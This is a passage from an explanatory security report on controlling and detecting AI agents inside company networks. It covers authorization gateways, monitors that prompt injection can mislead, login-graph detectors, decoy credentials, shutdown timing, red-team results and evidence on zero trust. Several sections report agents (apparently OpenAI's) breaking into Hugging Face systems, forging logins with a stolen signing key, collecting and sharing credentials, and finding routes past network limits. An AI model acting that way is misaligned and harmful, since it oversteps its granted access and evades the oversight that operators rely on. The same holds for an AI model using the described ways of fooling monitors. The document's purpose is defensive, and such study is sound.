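This rule would be too crude for the invoice agent, which has to read confidential orders and then open tickets that go to suppliers. The company would need to track the data instead, so that a supplier could receive details of its own orders but nobody else's. Tracking the data also helps when two agents divide the work. If one agent reads the orders and leaves them in a shared document for another to send, each session looks harmless by itself. A label attached to the orders would reveal the problem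 if it survived copying and rewording, which is difficult to ensure when a language model rewrites the text.

Payments raise a similar problem. Suppose a support agent needs approval for refunds above $500. It could give a customer ten credits of $450 and pay out $4,500 without asking anyone. Tallam proposes requiring approval for any action that transfers value, whatever the tool is called. That would catch the credits, but it would also send every small refund to a person, which brings back the problem of too many requests. A running total for each customer would let ordinary refunds through without approval and stop the second credit in this example. The total would have to cover all the company's agents, because ten agents could otherwise pay one credit each.

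### Deciding models that attackers mislead

Moving the decision to a separate model helps only if an attacker can't mislead that model too. Tran and colleagues admit that an attacker could get the semantic engine to approve a forbidden action by manipulating the context the agent supplies. For example, an invoice might state that the accounts department had approved a comparison of suppliers' prices. If the agent passed this on as the reason for its request, the second model might accept it as well.

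Roy and colleagues claim that one compromised agent in their system can block access but cannot grant it alone. But the agents all use the same model, and the system puts text from the request directly into their prompts, so a single planted sentence might mislead several agents at once. The researchers did not test such attacks. Even without an attack, the system wrongly allowed 3.75% of the bad requests. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, a persistent agent would need about 27 attempts on average to get through.

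A safer arrangement lets the model do nothing except deny actions that the fixed rules would allow. A misled model could then stop legitimate work, but it couldn't permit anything the rules forbid. OpenAI found that a second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked, which suggests that such a reviewer is useful as an extra layer.

### Delay and attacks on the gateway

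According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a multistep job involves dozens to hundreds of tool calls. For a job with 200 calls, Tallam's engine would add about 3 milliseconds at its slowest average speed, not counting the trip to the gateway. Roy and colleagues' core agents would add about two and a half hours at 46 seconds a call. The researchers ran the model without a graphics processor and expect one to reduce the delay substantially, but they haven't tested this.

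*Authorization Architectures* warns that attackers can exploit a system that skips checks on low-stakes calls, approves calls in batches or reuses old decisions without checking the new context. If the company's gateway reused an earlier decision to let the agent read order 4417, the agent could still read the order after the invoice was closed.

A better approach is to check calls that match a known safe pattern with quick rules and reserve the slow check for the rest. An attacker could then flood the slow check with borderline calls. Roy and colleagues' prototype handled at most 0.61 requests a minute, so one borderline call every hundred seconds or so would use up its capacity. The company would then have to choose between letting calls through unchecked and stopping work. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, which is safer but lets an attacker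 cause an outage. Separate queues and rate limits for each agent would at least keep one agent from blocking the others.

The gateway is also a valuable target, because it can connect to every tool and may hold the passwords for them. Like OpenAI's Artifactory, it is a shared service that processes requests from untrusted agents. A flaw in a central gateway endangers every agent's tools, while a sidecar exposes fewer systems if an attacker takes it over. However, a central gateway on another machine is safer from an agent that breaks out onto its own host.

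Tallam calls a compromise of the component that decides whether to allow each action "catastrophic". Because its rules always give the same answer to the same request, an auditor can rerun logged decisions and find any that don't match the policy. Such an audit reveals the damage only afterwards, and only if the log is intact. In 2,000 trials that each deleted one record, linking every record to the one before it exposed 88.2% of the deletions. It missed those at the end of the log, where no later record pointed to the missing one. Regularly certifying the latest record as well exposed every deletion.

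The example company can limit the damage by keeping the gateway off the internet and giving it a separate, restricted account for each tool. If the gateway's account on the order database can only read orders, an intruder who takes over the gateway can't use that account to change them.

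## Detecting an agent that moves between systems

An agent that gets past a gateway or a network rule still leaves traces. Machines log logins, network equipment logs connections, and cloud services log the credential used for each request. Lateral-movement detection means searching these logs for connections that an intruder makes from a machine they already control to another on the same network. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) explains that this is hard because intruders often use the same remote-access tools as administrators, so a malicious login can look like ordinary maintenance.

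### Rules, anomaly scores and decoys

A detection rule describes a known behaviour, such as a web server starting a command shell. Analysts can easily see why a rule raised an alert. But a company needs many rules to cover all the tools an intruder might use, and some rules will also raise alerts on legitimate administrators' activity.

An anomaly detector doesn't need a description of the attack. It represents the company's logins as a graph, with a point for each machine and an arrow for each login. This graph shows the connections that took place, unlike the one used to calculate a blast radius, which shows all the possible ones. The detector learns which logins are usual during a training period, then scores each new login by how unusual it is. But a lot of harmless work is also unusual. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) adds such work to its artificial test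 logs, including engineers responding to an outage, nightly backups and the launch of a new service.

A decoy is a fake asset with no legitimate use, so any use of it is suspicious. Engineers call a decoy machine or service a honeypot and decoy data a honeytoken. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising honeytokens as fake accounts, files, database records and credentials. The example company could leave a fake administrator password on the invoice agent's machine and raise an alert when anyone tries to log in with it.

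### How Hopper follows logins

The standard example of a login-graph detector is *Hopper*, which Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) built and tested with the file-storage company Dropbox. They reasoned that intruders move around a network to reach something their first victim can't access, so at some point an intruder has to switch to another person's credentials and enter a machine the first victim doesn't use. Hopper looks for chains of logins that include both.

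Suppose an intruder controls an accountant's laptop at the example company. They log in to the ticket system with the accountant's password, find a technician's password there, and use it to log in to the order database. Hopper would process these logins as follows:

1. It discards routine logins, such as print jobs and automated connections that the security team has approved.
2. It links logins into paths. The login to the database came from the ticket system less than 24 hours after the accountant's login arrived there, so the two may belong together. Dropbox chose 24 hours because it allows no longer session.
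3. It identifies who started the path. The first login came from the accountant's laptop, so Hopper names the accountant.
4. It looks for a switch of credentials. If the technician hadn't logged in to the ticket system in the previous 24 hours, the switch is clear. Hopper then raises an alert if the path includes a machine the accountant hasn't used in the past 30 days.
5. If the technician had logged in recently, either person could have made the second login. Hopper then scores the path by how rare its logins are and how rarely any path has connected the laptop to the database. It raises an alert if the path is at least as suspicious as the worst ones of the past month. The company decides how many of these alerts it can handle, and the researchers chose five a day.

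Dropbox's logs contained 784 million successful logins between 2,327 machines over 15 months. They included no known intrusion, so the researchers inserted 326 simulated attacks. They also used one attack by Dropbox's red team, which tests the company's defenses by attacking its systems. The detector, Hopper, caught 309 of the 327 attacks (94.5%), with about nine false alarms a day. An earlier detector that scored every login by its rarity produced nearly eight times as many false alarms when catching the same number of attacks.

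Nine of the 18 missed attacks involved wrong information in the logs about a machine or its owner. In the other nine, the simulated intruder used only routes that legitimate users had taken on at least three earlier days.

The red team's attack is the best evidence because the researchers finalized Hopper's design before looking at that attack. They wrote the other attacks themselves, and all of those moved between machines by logging in. Hopper can't detect an intruder who enters the next machine through a software flaw and leaves no login record.

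### A million logins a day

Suppose a company records a million logins a day, five of them malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malicious logins and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces:

- 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 true alerts
- 999,995 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Only about one alert in 212 is real. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, the company needs 21 full-time analysts to read them. This is an example of the base-rate problem, because harmless logins outnumber malicious ones by about 200,000 to one, and even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces far more false alerts than real ones. For half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one harmless login in 210,000.

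The company can reduce false alarms by accepting that it will miss some malicious logins. If all five belong to one intrusion, a single alert is enough to start an investigation. Suppose a stricter threshold catches each malicious login only half the time but cuts false alarms to 100 a day. If misses are independent, the detector will still catch at least one of the five 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

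Hopper mainly avoids the problem by checking far fewer logins. Dropbox recorded about 1.8 million logins a day during the test, and Hopper's filters cut that to about 7,400. The false-alarm rate on the remaining logins was 0.12%, slightly worse than in the example, but that meant only nine false alarms a day. The method therefore depends heavily on the discarded logins being harmless. About 30 automated connections accounted for more than 16 million of the discarded logins, and a company that uses agents will have many more such connections.

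### Newer detectors on more realistic data

Most later researchers have tested their detectors on two public datasets. LANL contains 58 days of logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, including a red team's attack. OpTC comes from a simulated company network built for DARPA, the US defence research agency.

Larroche, of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, found that researchers had often made these tests easier than real detection. Some removed users whose accounts the red team had never touched, which a defender can't do without already knowing which accounts were attacked. Larroche retested three well-known detectors on 370 million LANL events, of which 702 were malicious. The main measure was average precision, the share of alerts that are real, averaged over all levels of detection. The best detector, Argus, scored 0.09%, down from a reported 32%. This was hundreds of times better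 than chance, but only about one alert in 1,100 was real. On OpTC, the three detectors performed at or below chance in ranking lateral movement above harmless connections.

King, Trindade and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGFM*, report a much higher average precision on LANL, 76%. They treat a route through the network as a sentence and train a small language model to predict its missing machines. The detector flags connections to which the model assigns a low probability. Their test used only public datasets, and on LANL it covered one login protocol and the first 14 days. They also didn't separate training from testing by date, so the model could learn from harmless logins made after the attack had begun. About 0.15% of their LANL test connections were malicious, compared with 0.0002% of the events in Larroche's version, so the two tests don't show how well CyberGFM would perform on that version.

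Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, went beyond the public datasets by merging recordings of three simulated attacks into a day of traffic from a real company. In one of the three tests, Argus caught 528 attack events and wrongly flagged 1,529,202 harmless ones.

In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) compared five detectors under the same conditions and added a simple one of their own, with no neural network. The simple detector came first on two of four datasets. Even so, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 34% of attack events on the LANL dataset and under 4% on each of the other three. In three of the eight cases that Zhao and Hassan could measure, an intruder could hide everything a complex detector had caught by adding two harmless-looking connections around each malicious one. To choose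 those connections, the intruder would need to know the detector's internal workings.

Uber has published the best evidence from everyday use, although its detector looks for misuse of agents in general and doesn't measure lateral movement. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector, which reads the records coding agents keep on employees' laptops, including the user's request, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. A language model quickly screens every session, and a second model investigates the suspicious ones, with access to the tools' source code and the company's policies.

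On a benchmark of 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks, Uber's detector caught 28 attacks and raised no false alarms. It caught only one of the five attacks that abused permissions. With so few harmless tasks, the absence of false alarms is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5% (Wilson interval). At that rate, the detector would raise about 150 false alarms for every 10,000 sessions, and it processes more than that each day in production. Analysts judged 49% of its production alerts false and another 17% real but harmless, mostly from Uber's own security tests. The production figures don't show how many attacks the detector missed.

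| Detector | Data | Tested outside public datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Dropbox logins with 326 simulated attacks and one by a red team | Yes | 309 of 327 attacks, nine false alarms a day |
| Argus, retested by Larroche | LANL | No | Average precision of 0.09% |
| CyberGFM | LANL and two other public datasets | No | Average precision of 76% on LANL |
| Argus, retested by Wang and colleagues | A day of company traffic with simulated attacks | Yes | 528 attack events and 1.5 million false alerts in one test |
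| Simple detector of Zhao and Hassan | Four public datasets | No | At best 34% of attack events at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
| Uber's detector | Agent sessions in production | Yes | 49% of alerts false |

### What changes when the intruder is an agent

Hopper's designers assumed an intruder who moves by hand, and several of its rules fail with agents. For example, Hopper ignores single logins from any machine less than a week old, to avoid false alarms from new employees. An agent's container may exist for only an hour, so if the company treated each container as a new machine, Hopper would never raise an alert about a single login from one. The company could instead represent the agent in Hopper's graph by its workload identity, which stays the same when the container is replaced.

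Hopper also records an owner only for laptops and similar machines. Suppose the invoice agent runs on a server that nobody else has logged in to that day, and an intruder uses the technician's password for their first login from that server to another machine. Hopper would attribute the path to the technician and detect no switch of credentials. Listing the agent as the server's owner would fix this.

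Ordinary agents also behave less regularly than people. A coding agent may contact a machine for the first time because it has a new task, so a rare connection is weaker evidence of an attack. Agents also work quickly, which makes delays in detection more serious. Zhao and Hassan replayed 18 combinations of detector and dataset, and none could raise an alert as events arrived, because the detectors first collect events into a window. The median wait was 40 minutes.

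Some agents are easier to watch than people because their jobs are narrow. An invoice agent that needs only four servers can trigger an alert whenever it tries to connect to any other. If 20 such agents each made one harmless mistake of this kind every ten days, the company would get about two false alerts a day, and an intruder who made five forbidden attempts would stand out. These alerts don't work for a coding agent whose needs change with every job. They also don't detect movement through a permitted service, such as when a system installs a tampered package from the package mirror.

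Elastic applies a similar idea in its account of the Hugging Face intrusion. It recommends watching for four events that were part of that attack and are hard for an intruder to avoid:

- A program that processes data starts a command shell or a download tool.
- A program collects credentials from files or settings.
- Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, for example to read many stored secrets.
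- A new or AI-related program contacts an unusual address.

Hugging Face's dataset workers had a narrow job, so it would have been suspicious for one to start a shell or request new tokens from Kubernetes. Elastic advises companies to keep rules that detect such behavior on even for approved agents, because an agent can be compromised and still run as an approved program.

Elastic sells the rules, and it chose them after Hugging Face published the stages of the attack. It then used mock data to replay the attack through its product for grouping related alerts. The exercise shows that each stage can produce a recognisable event, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the same rules would raise on an ordinary day at Hugging Face. Elastic doesn't claim to cover every variant the agents tried, or an agent program built to evade its rules.

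Agents may also reveal themselves by how they work. Hugging Face's responders saw them repeat actions that had already succeeded, follow a skilful attack with a malformed command, and include benchmark names in their searches. Elastic recommends using such signs only as context for other alerts. They can help an investigator recognise that the intruder is an agent, but a company's own agents also repeat actions and make mistakes. The benchmark names came from the agents' task, and an agent working for a criminal would have no reason to include them.

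Encrypted traffic also contains clues to which agent sent it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a method, AgentPrint, that identified the agent behind recorded traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 is perfect. To use this method, the company would need equipment on the traffic's route and a trained model for each agent and provider. The result would still be only probable, and it wouldn't identify the user or program responsible.

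A record of the agent's conversation can't replace network logs, because an intruder who has tampered with a tool can act without the model ever mentioning it. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent for the time in India. A detector based on GPT-4.1 judged the session harmless because the agent appeared only to have used a clock tool. But the network trace showed extensive requests to an internal device over SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. These requests were consistent with an attempt to copy the device's configuration. The case was chosen to illustrate the paper's method, so it doesn't show how often conversation records miss such activity.

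### Decoys that agents ignore, and decoys they take

Decoys seem like a good solution to the base-rate problem because, in theory, nobody has an innocent reason to touch one. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested this with small language models attacking a mock service holding protected records.

In two early runs, Ghifiardi placed a fake backup file and a fake internal interface near the real service. A debugging page also leaked the service's real key. The agent took the key and exported the records in six requests. It ignored the decoys because it already had a working route and no reason to explore.

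Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a smaller model and three versions of the debugging page:

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the gateway cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Offers a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak was enough to prevent the theft. The decoy key did not measurably help prevent it, but it revealed the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. A decoy should therefore be somewhere an intruder has to look. In July, the agents read a Hugging Face secret store that held 136 keys. If one of those had been a decoy, an agent might well have tried it and set off an alert.

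Legitimate agents may also come across decoys meant for intruders. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page, used the decoy key instead and lost its access. A legitimate agent in a different test saw the decoy but didn't use it. A company therefore can't treat the use of a decoy as proof of an attack, though these were single runs with small models and don't show how often such mistakes happen. An outsider who discovered a decoy password could even put it in an invoice, hoping that the invoice agent would use it and get shut down.

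The example company can reduce this risk by putting the decoy in a file or secret store that the invoice agent never needs to open for its job. Anything that uses the decoy has then already done something outside that job.

Decoys may also help identify an attacker. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) examines how a defender could use the requests and commands an intruder leaves on a decoy machine to identify the intruder's language model and harness. Such a method could have been useful in July, when OpenAI realised only a week after the intrusion ended that its own agents might be responsible.

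### From an alert to a shutdown

An alert limits the damage only if a person or program acts on it before the agent moves on. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) argues that defenders have relied on human intruders pausing between the stages of an attack, while agents can run the stages without pausing. Rapid7 sells detection services, but the published times support its argument.

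| Who | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Login to a decoy until the gateway refuses the attacker's next request, in a test by Ghifiardi | At most 0.3 seconds |
| Attacker | Successful attacks on simulated networks with Incalmo | 12 to 54 minutes |
| Attacker | Theft of Hugging Face's credentials until an agent posted them for others | 26 minutes |
| Defender | Median wait before the graph detectors score events | 40 minutes |
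| Defender | Wait for the next hourly collection at Uber | Up to 1 hour |
| Defender | OpenAI's target for notifying staff and then deciding whether to pause | Up to 1 hour |
| Attacker | First code on a Hugging Face worker until control across several clusters | Under 13 hours |

A one-hour response would have been too slow to stop any of the successful Incalmo attacks, even if the alert had come in the first minute. At Hugging Face, the same response time could have stopped most of the spread between clusters. OpenAI's response on 19 July took more than five hours. A company that relies on people to stop agents therefore also needs network limits that delay an intruder by hours.

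Faster detection doesn't help if nobody is allowed to act on it. The OpenAI staff who investigated the 27 June alert understood much of what the agents were doing but let the run continue. The example company should decide in advance that whoever is on duty may pause any agent without asking the department that uses it. OpenAI's new rule makes pausing the default, which rightly requires anyone who wants a run to continue to justify it.

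The analyst on duty also has to understand the alert quickly. Rapid7 expects this to become the slowest step, since an agent can produce thousands of events while the analyst is still piecing together the first few. Grouping alerts by agent and by credential would let the analyst read one history instead of hundreds of separate warnings.

Automatic shutdown removes the wait, but it also acts on every false alert. In the example with a million logins, there would be about 211 mistaken stops for each correct one. If each mistaken stop cost the company $100 in lost work, a correct stop would have to save more than about $21,000 for automatic shutdown to pay for itself. If 34% of alerts required action, as at Uber, there would be about two mistaken stops for each correct one, and a saving of about $200 would be enough. The actual harm from a mistaken stop depends on the agent's job. Pausing the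 invoice agent would only delay its work, but stopping an agent halfway through changing a database could leave the database unusable.

A company can therefore match the response to the strength of the alert. After one unusual login, it might only block the agent from opening new connections until a person has looked at the login. If the agent uses a decoy password, the gateway could suspend its access at once. Ghifiardi made these suspensions last 15 minutes, so that an agent suspended by mistake would regain access automatically. A real intruder could wait out the 15 minutes, so someone has to review the case before access returns.

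Even a fast alert can come too late to prevent some harm. Uber found that by the time its detector reported a leaked credential, the credential had often already left the company. Li and colleagues added a check that scans each prompt for passwords and keys before the coding agent receives it, and blocks the prompt if necessary. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real. The check works because many keys have a recognisable pattern, but it can't determine whether a login by a valid account is part of an attack.

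The shutdown also has to stop the right agent. In Ghifiardi's tests with several attacking agents, the gateway cut off each agent that used the decoy, and the others kept their access. But agents may share what they steal, as they did in July, so responders also have to revoke the stolen credential. They need a reliable identity for each agent too, because if the gateway identifies agents by network address, a block may cut off every other program that shares the address.

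An intruder could also send a false alert to make the company shut down its own agents. Ghifiardi's gateway accepts only signed alerts less than 30 seconds old and refuses any it has already seen. In the cloud test, it rejected a forged alert and a replayed one, and a legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests after the attacker had lost access. The 0.3-second response comes from this same small test, which had one attacker and no normal workload. A company would have to repeat the test under its own traffic, using an agent that already holds valid credentials, and measure how far the agent gets before its access ends.

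## What zero-trust deployments have shown

No one appears to have tested zero trust directly by attacking similar networks with and without it and comparing how far the intruders got. The closest evidence comes from testers who attack real organisations with permission, and from a few breaches that the victims described in detail. Nearly all the attackers were people, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to AI agents.

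### CISA's tests on working networks

CISA's red team plays a hostile intruder and tries to reach an organisation's most sensitive systems undetected. CISA (2023) describes a three-month attack on a large infrastructure operator. A 2024 CISA advisory covers an attack on a large federal agency, and CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* covers one on a second infrastructure operator. In August 2026 CISA reported simultaneous attacks on a government organisation and a water utility, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

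In all five organisations the testers took control of the Windows domain, which is the set of accounts and machines that Active Directory manages.

| Organisation | What helped the testers spread | What held | Limit of that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First infrastructure operator | Servers that install software at every site | A second-factor prompt on one sensitive system | The test ended before the team could try a way around it |
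| Federal agency | Old administrator passwords on an open file share | A lack of Windows passwords, which kept the team in one section | The team entered the Windows section separately |
| Second infrastructure operator | Keys on a file share with a protection switched off | No route found to the industrial devices | The team still reached a monitoring screen |
| Government organisation | Readable passwords and cloud keys that never expired | None reported | Defenders noticed nothing |
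| Water utility | A readable password in a settings file | An outbound block on a machine next to the industrial network | Defenders also isolated that machine |

Five organisations are a small sample. Four of them had asked for the test, so they may care more about security than most. The attacks also tested individual controls rather than a complete zero-trust design. CISA recommended zero trust to the second operator only afterwards, as a long-term effort.

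### How the testers spread

The first operator had divided its network by site, and each site into subnets with firewalls between them. The testers sent phishing emails to seven employees and got onto two workstations. A second round of emails got them onto the workstation of a user with administrator rights on a document server. That server kept the login tickets of everyone who had used it, and the testers used it to capture a domain controller's ticket.

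The testers used this ticket to copy the secret that Active Directory uses to sign all its login tickets. Nobody had changed the password behind it for over a decade. They could now forge a login for any user, much as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory's signing key.

The firewalls between sites didn't stop the testers, because the rules let traffic through to the servers that install software on the operator's machines. At one site, only domain controllers could cross between two subnets, so the testers went through those. The example company's backup server posed the same problem.

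The operator also trusted a range of 65,536 public addresses because its security team's cloud systems used them. The testers rented an address in the same range from the same cloud provider, and a workstation inside the network connected to it. Okta's address rule worked against the Drift thieves, but such a rule works only if outsiders can't get an address on the list.

The federal agency had much weaker internal barriers. CISA found that its internal servers could reach almost any other machine in the domain. A former employee had left a file of passwords on an open share. Two of the accounts in it had administrator rights over large parts of the network and passwords more than eight years old.

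The testers then followed the agency's links to other organisations. They cracked the password of an account at one partner, but the account had too few rights to be useful there. That partner had a trusted link to a second partner, where the testers cracked an administrator's password and took over a machine. Each organisation had presumably agreed to its own links, but neither the agency nor the second partner would have found this route by reviewing only its direct connections.

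At the second infrastructure operator, the testers started from a web shell, a hidden page for running commands, that an earlier security test had left on a web server. The server could open a file share containing the home folders of hundreds of users. Such shares normally prevent one machine's administrator from reading everyone's files, but the operator had turned this protection off to keep a few old systems working. The testers became administrators of the web server and collected 61 private keys from the share. About two weeks after getting in, they had taken over a domain controller.

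Most of this operator's Linux servers had no direct internet access, so the testers sent their traffic through an open internal proxy that did. OpenAI's agents later found the same kind of transitive path through a package repository.

### What stopped them

At the first operator, the testers had full control of a workstation connected to a sensitive system and had found what looked like the password. They were stopped because the system also required a passcode from a second device, which they didn't have. They failed to get into a second sensitive system only because the three months ran out while they still had a workable plan.

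The federal agency's case shows why an arrow in the blast-radius graph requires both a connection and a credential. The testers controlled the agency's entire section of Solaris servers, and the network would have let them into the Windows section, but they had no passwords for it. After they obtained Windows passwords another way, they showed that they could make the move without anyone noticing.

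The second operator's industrial network gives better evidence for segmentation. The testers controlled the Windows domain but found no path to the private subnet with the devices that run the physical plant. However, they found an operator's workstation, took credentials from the user's folder, and opened a screen for monitoring the plant. They stopped because time was short, and they hadn't found a way to take over the devices.

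Strong passwords also resisted cracking. The testers obtained scrambled passwords for 610 service accounts at the first operator and targeted 115 accounts at the second, but cracked none.

Blocking outbound traffic had mixed results. At the water utility, the testers reached a bastion host, a guarded machine that controls entry to a more sensitive network. The host couldn't connect to the internet, so they couldn't set up a channel to control it from outside. But at the federal agency, the testers controlled several servers that had no internet access by passing commands through other internal machines. An outbound block therefore needs to be paired with limits on internal connections.

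### Fast defenders and weak networks

The 2026 tests come closest to a controlled comparison because CISA attacked both organisations at the same time. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) calls the methods nearly identical.

Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the water utility's security staff isolated the first three workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The government organisation's tools also raised alerts, but thousands of false ones buried them. Staff dismissed a real alert about a server because they couldn't identify its owner. The testers could follow the staff's response by reading the security team's email.

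After losing its workstations, the red team asked the utility for a replacement with the same level of access. It used that workstation to take over the domain and reach business systems and cloud services. The utility's network thus had many of the same weaknesses as the government organisation's, but its defenders had acted quickly enough to keep the red team from using them.

The second half of the utility's test is more relevant to an AI agent than the first, which the defenders won by spotting malicious files as employees opened them. The invoice agent needs no such file because it already has a machine and several accounts. The defenders still detected some activity in the second half, when they noticed the testers on the bastion host and isolated that host.

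Starks also reports that neither organisation had a process for revoking stolen access tokens, and that neither applied Microsoft's Conditional Access, which can refuse a login based on its circumstances, to program identities, the kind AI agents use to log in.

Defenders did badly in the earlier tests too. At the first operator, the testers staged 13 events to provoke a response, such as creating administrator accounts and sending out a gigabyte of mock data. Ten of the events drew no response. At the federal agency, the testers told the security team about the attack after five months, and the security team still did not appear to be investigating. The second operator did better and reduced the testers' access to four machines, but only after CISA had reported the flaw that let them in.

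### The Navy's cloud platform

The US Defense Department has published more favourable results for Flank Speed, the Navy's Microsoft cloud platform for email, documents and other office work. The department divides zero trust into 152 activities, 91 at its "target" level and 61 at its "advanced" level. NIWC Atlantic, a naval engineering centre that took part in the assessment, reports that Flank Speed met all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones in spring 2024.

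The testers worked as a purple team, in which attackers and defenders cooperate. The Sixteenth Air Force, which runs similar assessments, says the teams fix a problem together and immediately repeat the test. This is a good way to improve a system, but a pass may reflect the system after repairs rather than as it was first tested. According to PEO Digital, the Navy office in charge of the platform, the assessors also relied partly on demonstrations of the service. Microsoft, which supplies the platform, took part.

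The result shows that a very large organisation can put nearly all the listed activities into practice on one modern platform. It doesn't show how far an intruder would get, because the published score counts activities, not machines compromised. CISA's tests measured how far an intruder got, but not how much zero trust each organisation had in place.

### Cloudflare and Microsoft, November 2023

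Cloudflare, which runs a global network for websites and sells zero-trust products, was among the customers affected when intruders broke into Okta's support systems in October 2023. Cloudflare soon reported that its security team had quickly found the full extent of the compromise and contained it. But staff had left four of the thousands of leaked credentials unchanged because they mistakenly believed nobody used them.

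*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, reports that an intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November. Cloudflare believes the intruder worked for a state. The intruder used a service token to get through Cloudflare's own gateway the next day, and used a service account with administrator rights to get into the internal wiki and bug tracker. The intruder also created a normal-looking employee account as a backup, later installed a remote-control program, and read source code.

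An automatic alert came on 23 November, two minutes after the intruder added the service account to an administrators' group. Staff disabled the account 35 minutes after the alert. By then the intruder had been in or around the company's systems for nine days. The last known activity was the following morning.

The intruder also tried and failed to enter other systems, including those for building and releasing software, configuring the network and raising alerts. Cloudflare attributes this to its access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys, which are small devices that employees use to log in. The security firm CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

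The failed attempts are fairly good evidence that the controls limited the spread, although Cloudflare did not say which control blocked each one and has an interest in crediting products it sells. Some of its other figures reflect what the intruder was looking for more than how well the controls worked. The intruder opened 36 of about two million tickets and 202 of 194,100 wiki pages, but had searched for particular subjects, such as remote access and tokens, and could probably have read far more.

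Microsoft suffered a worse breach that began in the same month. It reported in January 2024 that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard and links to Russian intelligence had guessed the password of an old test account that had no second factor. An old application in the same test environment still had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate environment. The intruders took over the application and used it to give their own programs access to corporate mailboxes.

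The attackers read email belonging to Microsoft's senior leaders and to its security and legal staff. Microsoft detected them on 12 January, six or seven weeks after they got in. In March it reported that the group had used information from the emails to reach some source code and internal systems.

| | Cloudflare | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Service credentials that nobody had replaced | Old test account without a second factor |
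| What carried the intruder further | Administrator rights in one group of applications | A test application's rights in the corporate environment |
| Time before detection | Nine days | Six or seven weeks |
| Known loss | Internal documents, tickets and source code | Executives' email, then some source code |

Both companies had overlooked an old identity, and the damage depended on what that identity could do. At Microsoft, it could be used to get from a test environment into the company's mail. The two incidents are not a fair comparison of a company with zero trust and one without it, because Microsoft also sells zero-trust products and promotes the approach, and the two intruders may have wanted different things.

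In both breaches, the most important permissions belonged to programs rather than people, so no employee would have noticed an odd login to their own account. A company that deploys hundreds of agents will create many more such identities, and some will outlast the projects they were made for.

Good internal controls also don't protect data that a company stores with outside vendors. In the Drift thefts of August 2025, intruders took Cloudflare's customer-support data from Salesforce. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious use of the tokens and reports that the intruders did not compromise its services or infrastructure.

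### Vendors' tests, insurance losses and breach costs

Companies that sell zero-trust products often cite three other kinds of study. In 2022 the security testing firm Bishop Fox emulated ransomware attacks on a network with and without Illumio's segmentation software. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2022* compared breached companies that had adopted zero trust with those that had not. In 2025 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, working for another vendor, Zscaler, estimated how much zero trust might have reduced past cyber losses.

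| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result | Funder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop Fox | An emulated network | Detection software with and without segmentation | Attacks stopped in about ten minutes, nearly four times as fast | Illumio | Illumio's product ran under test conditions, without years of exceptions |
| IBM | 550 breached organisations | With and without zero trust | Breaches cost about $1 million less on average | IBM | Companies with zero trust probably differ in other ways |
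| Marsh McLennan | Past cyber losses | Actual losses and an estimate with zero trust | Up to 31% lower | Zscaler | Nobody observed the second half of the comparison |

The Bishop Fox test is the only one of the three that changed the segmentation and measured the effect. It supports the modest claim that correctly configured rules slow down ransomware. Emulated networks usually lack the exceptions found in a real company's rules, such as the second infrastructure operator's file share.

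IBM's figure also can't show whether zero trust prevents breaches, because its sample includes only organisations that suffered one. Suppose a group of companies would have nine breaches costing $1 million each and one costing $10 million, for an average of $1.9 million. If zero trust prevented the nine small ones, the average would rise to $10 million even though the total had fallen from $19 million to $10 million. Conversely, the average could fall without any benefit from zero trust if the companies that adopted it also detected more small breaches.

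Insurers could produce much better evidence, because they ask customers about their security before a policy starts and know who later makes a claim. They could compare claims from companies of the same size and industry with and without segmentation. They would still have to check whether the answers were true. The first infrastructure operator, for example, could honestly have told an insurer that its network was segmented.

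### How far adoption has got

The Defense Department's strategy calls for zero trust across the department by fiscal year 2027. In 2025 MeriTalk, a government technology news service, still reported that the Flank Speed platform had completed 151 of the 152 zero-trust activities. Microsoft (2025) notes that the platform reached the target level three years before the deadline. Civilian agencies have further to go, and most of those in GAO's 2026 review had gaps even in their zero-trust plans.

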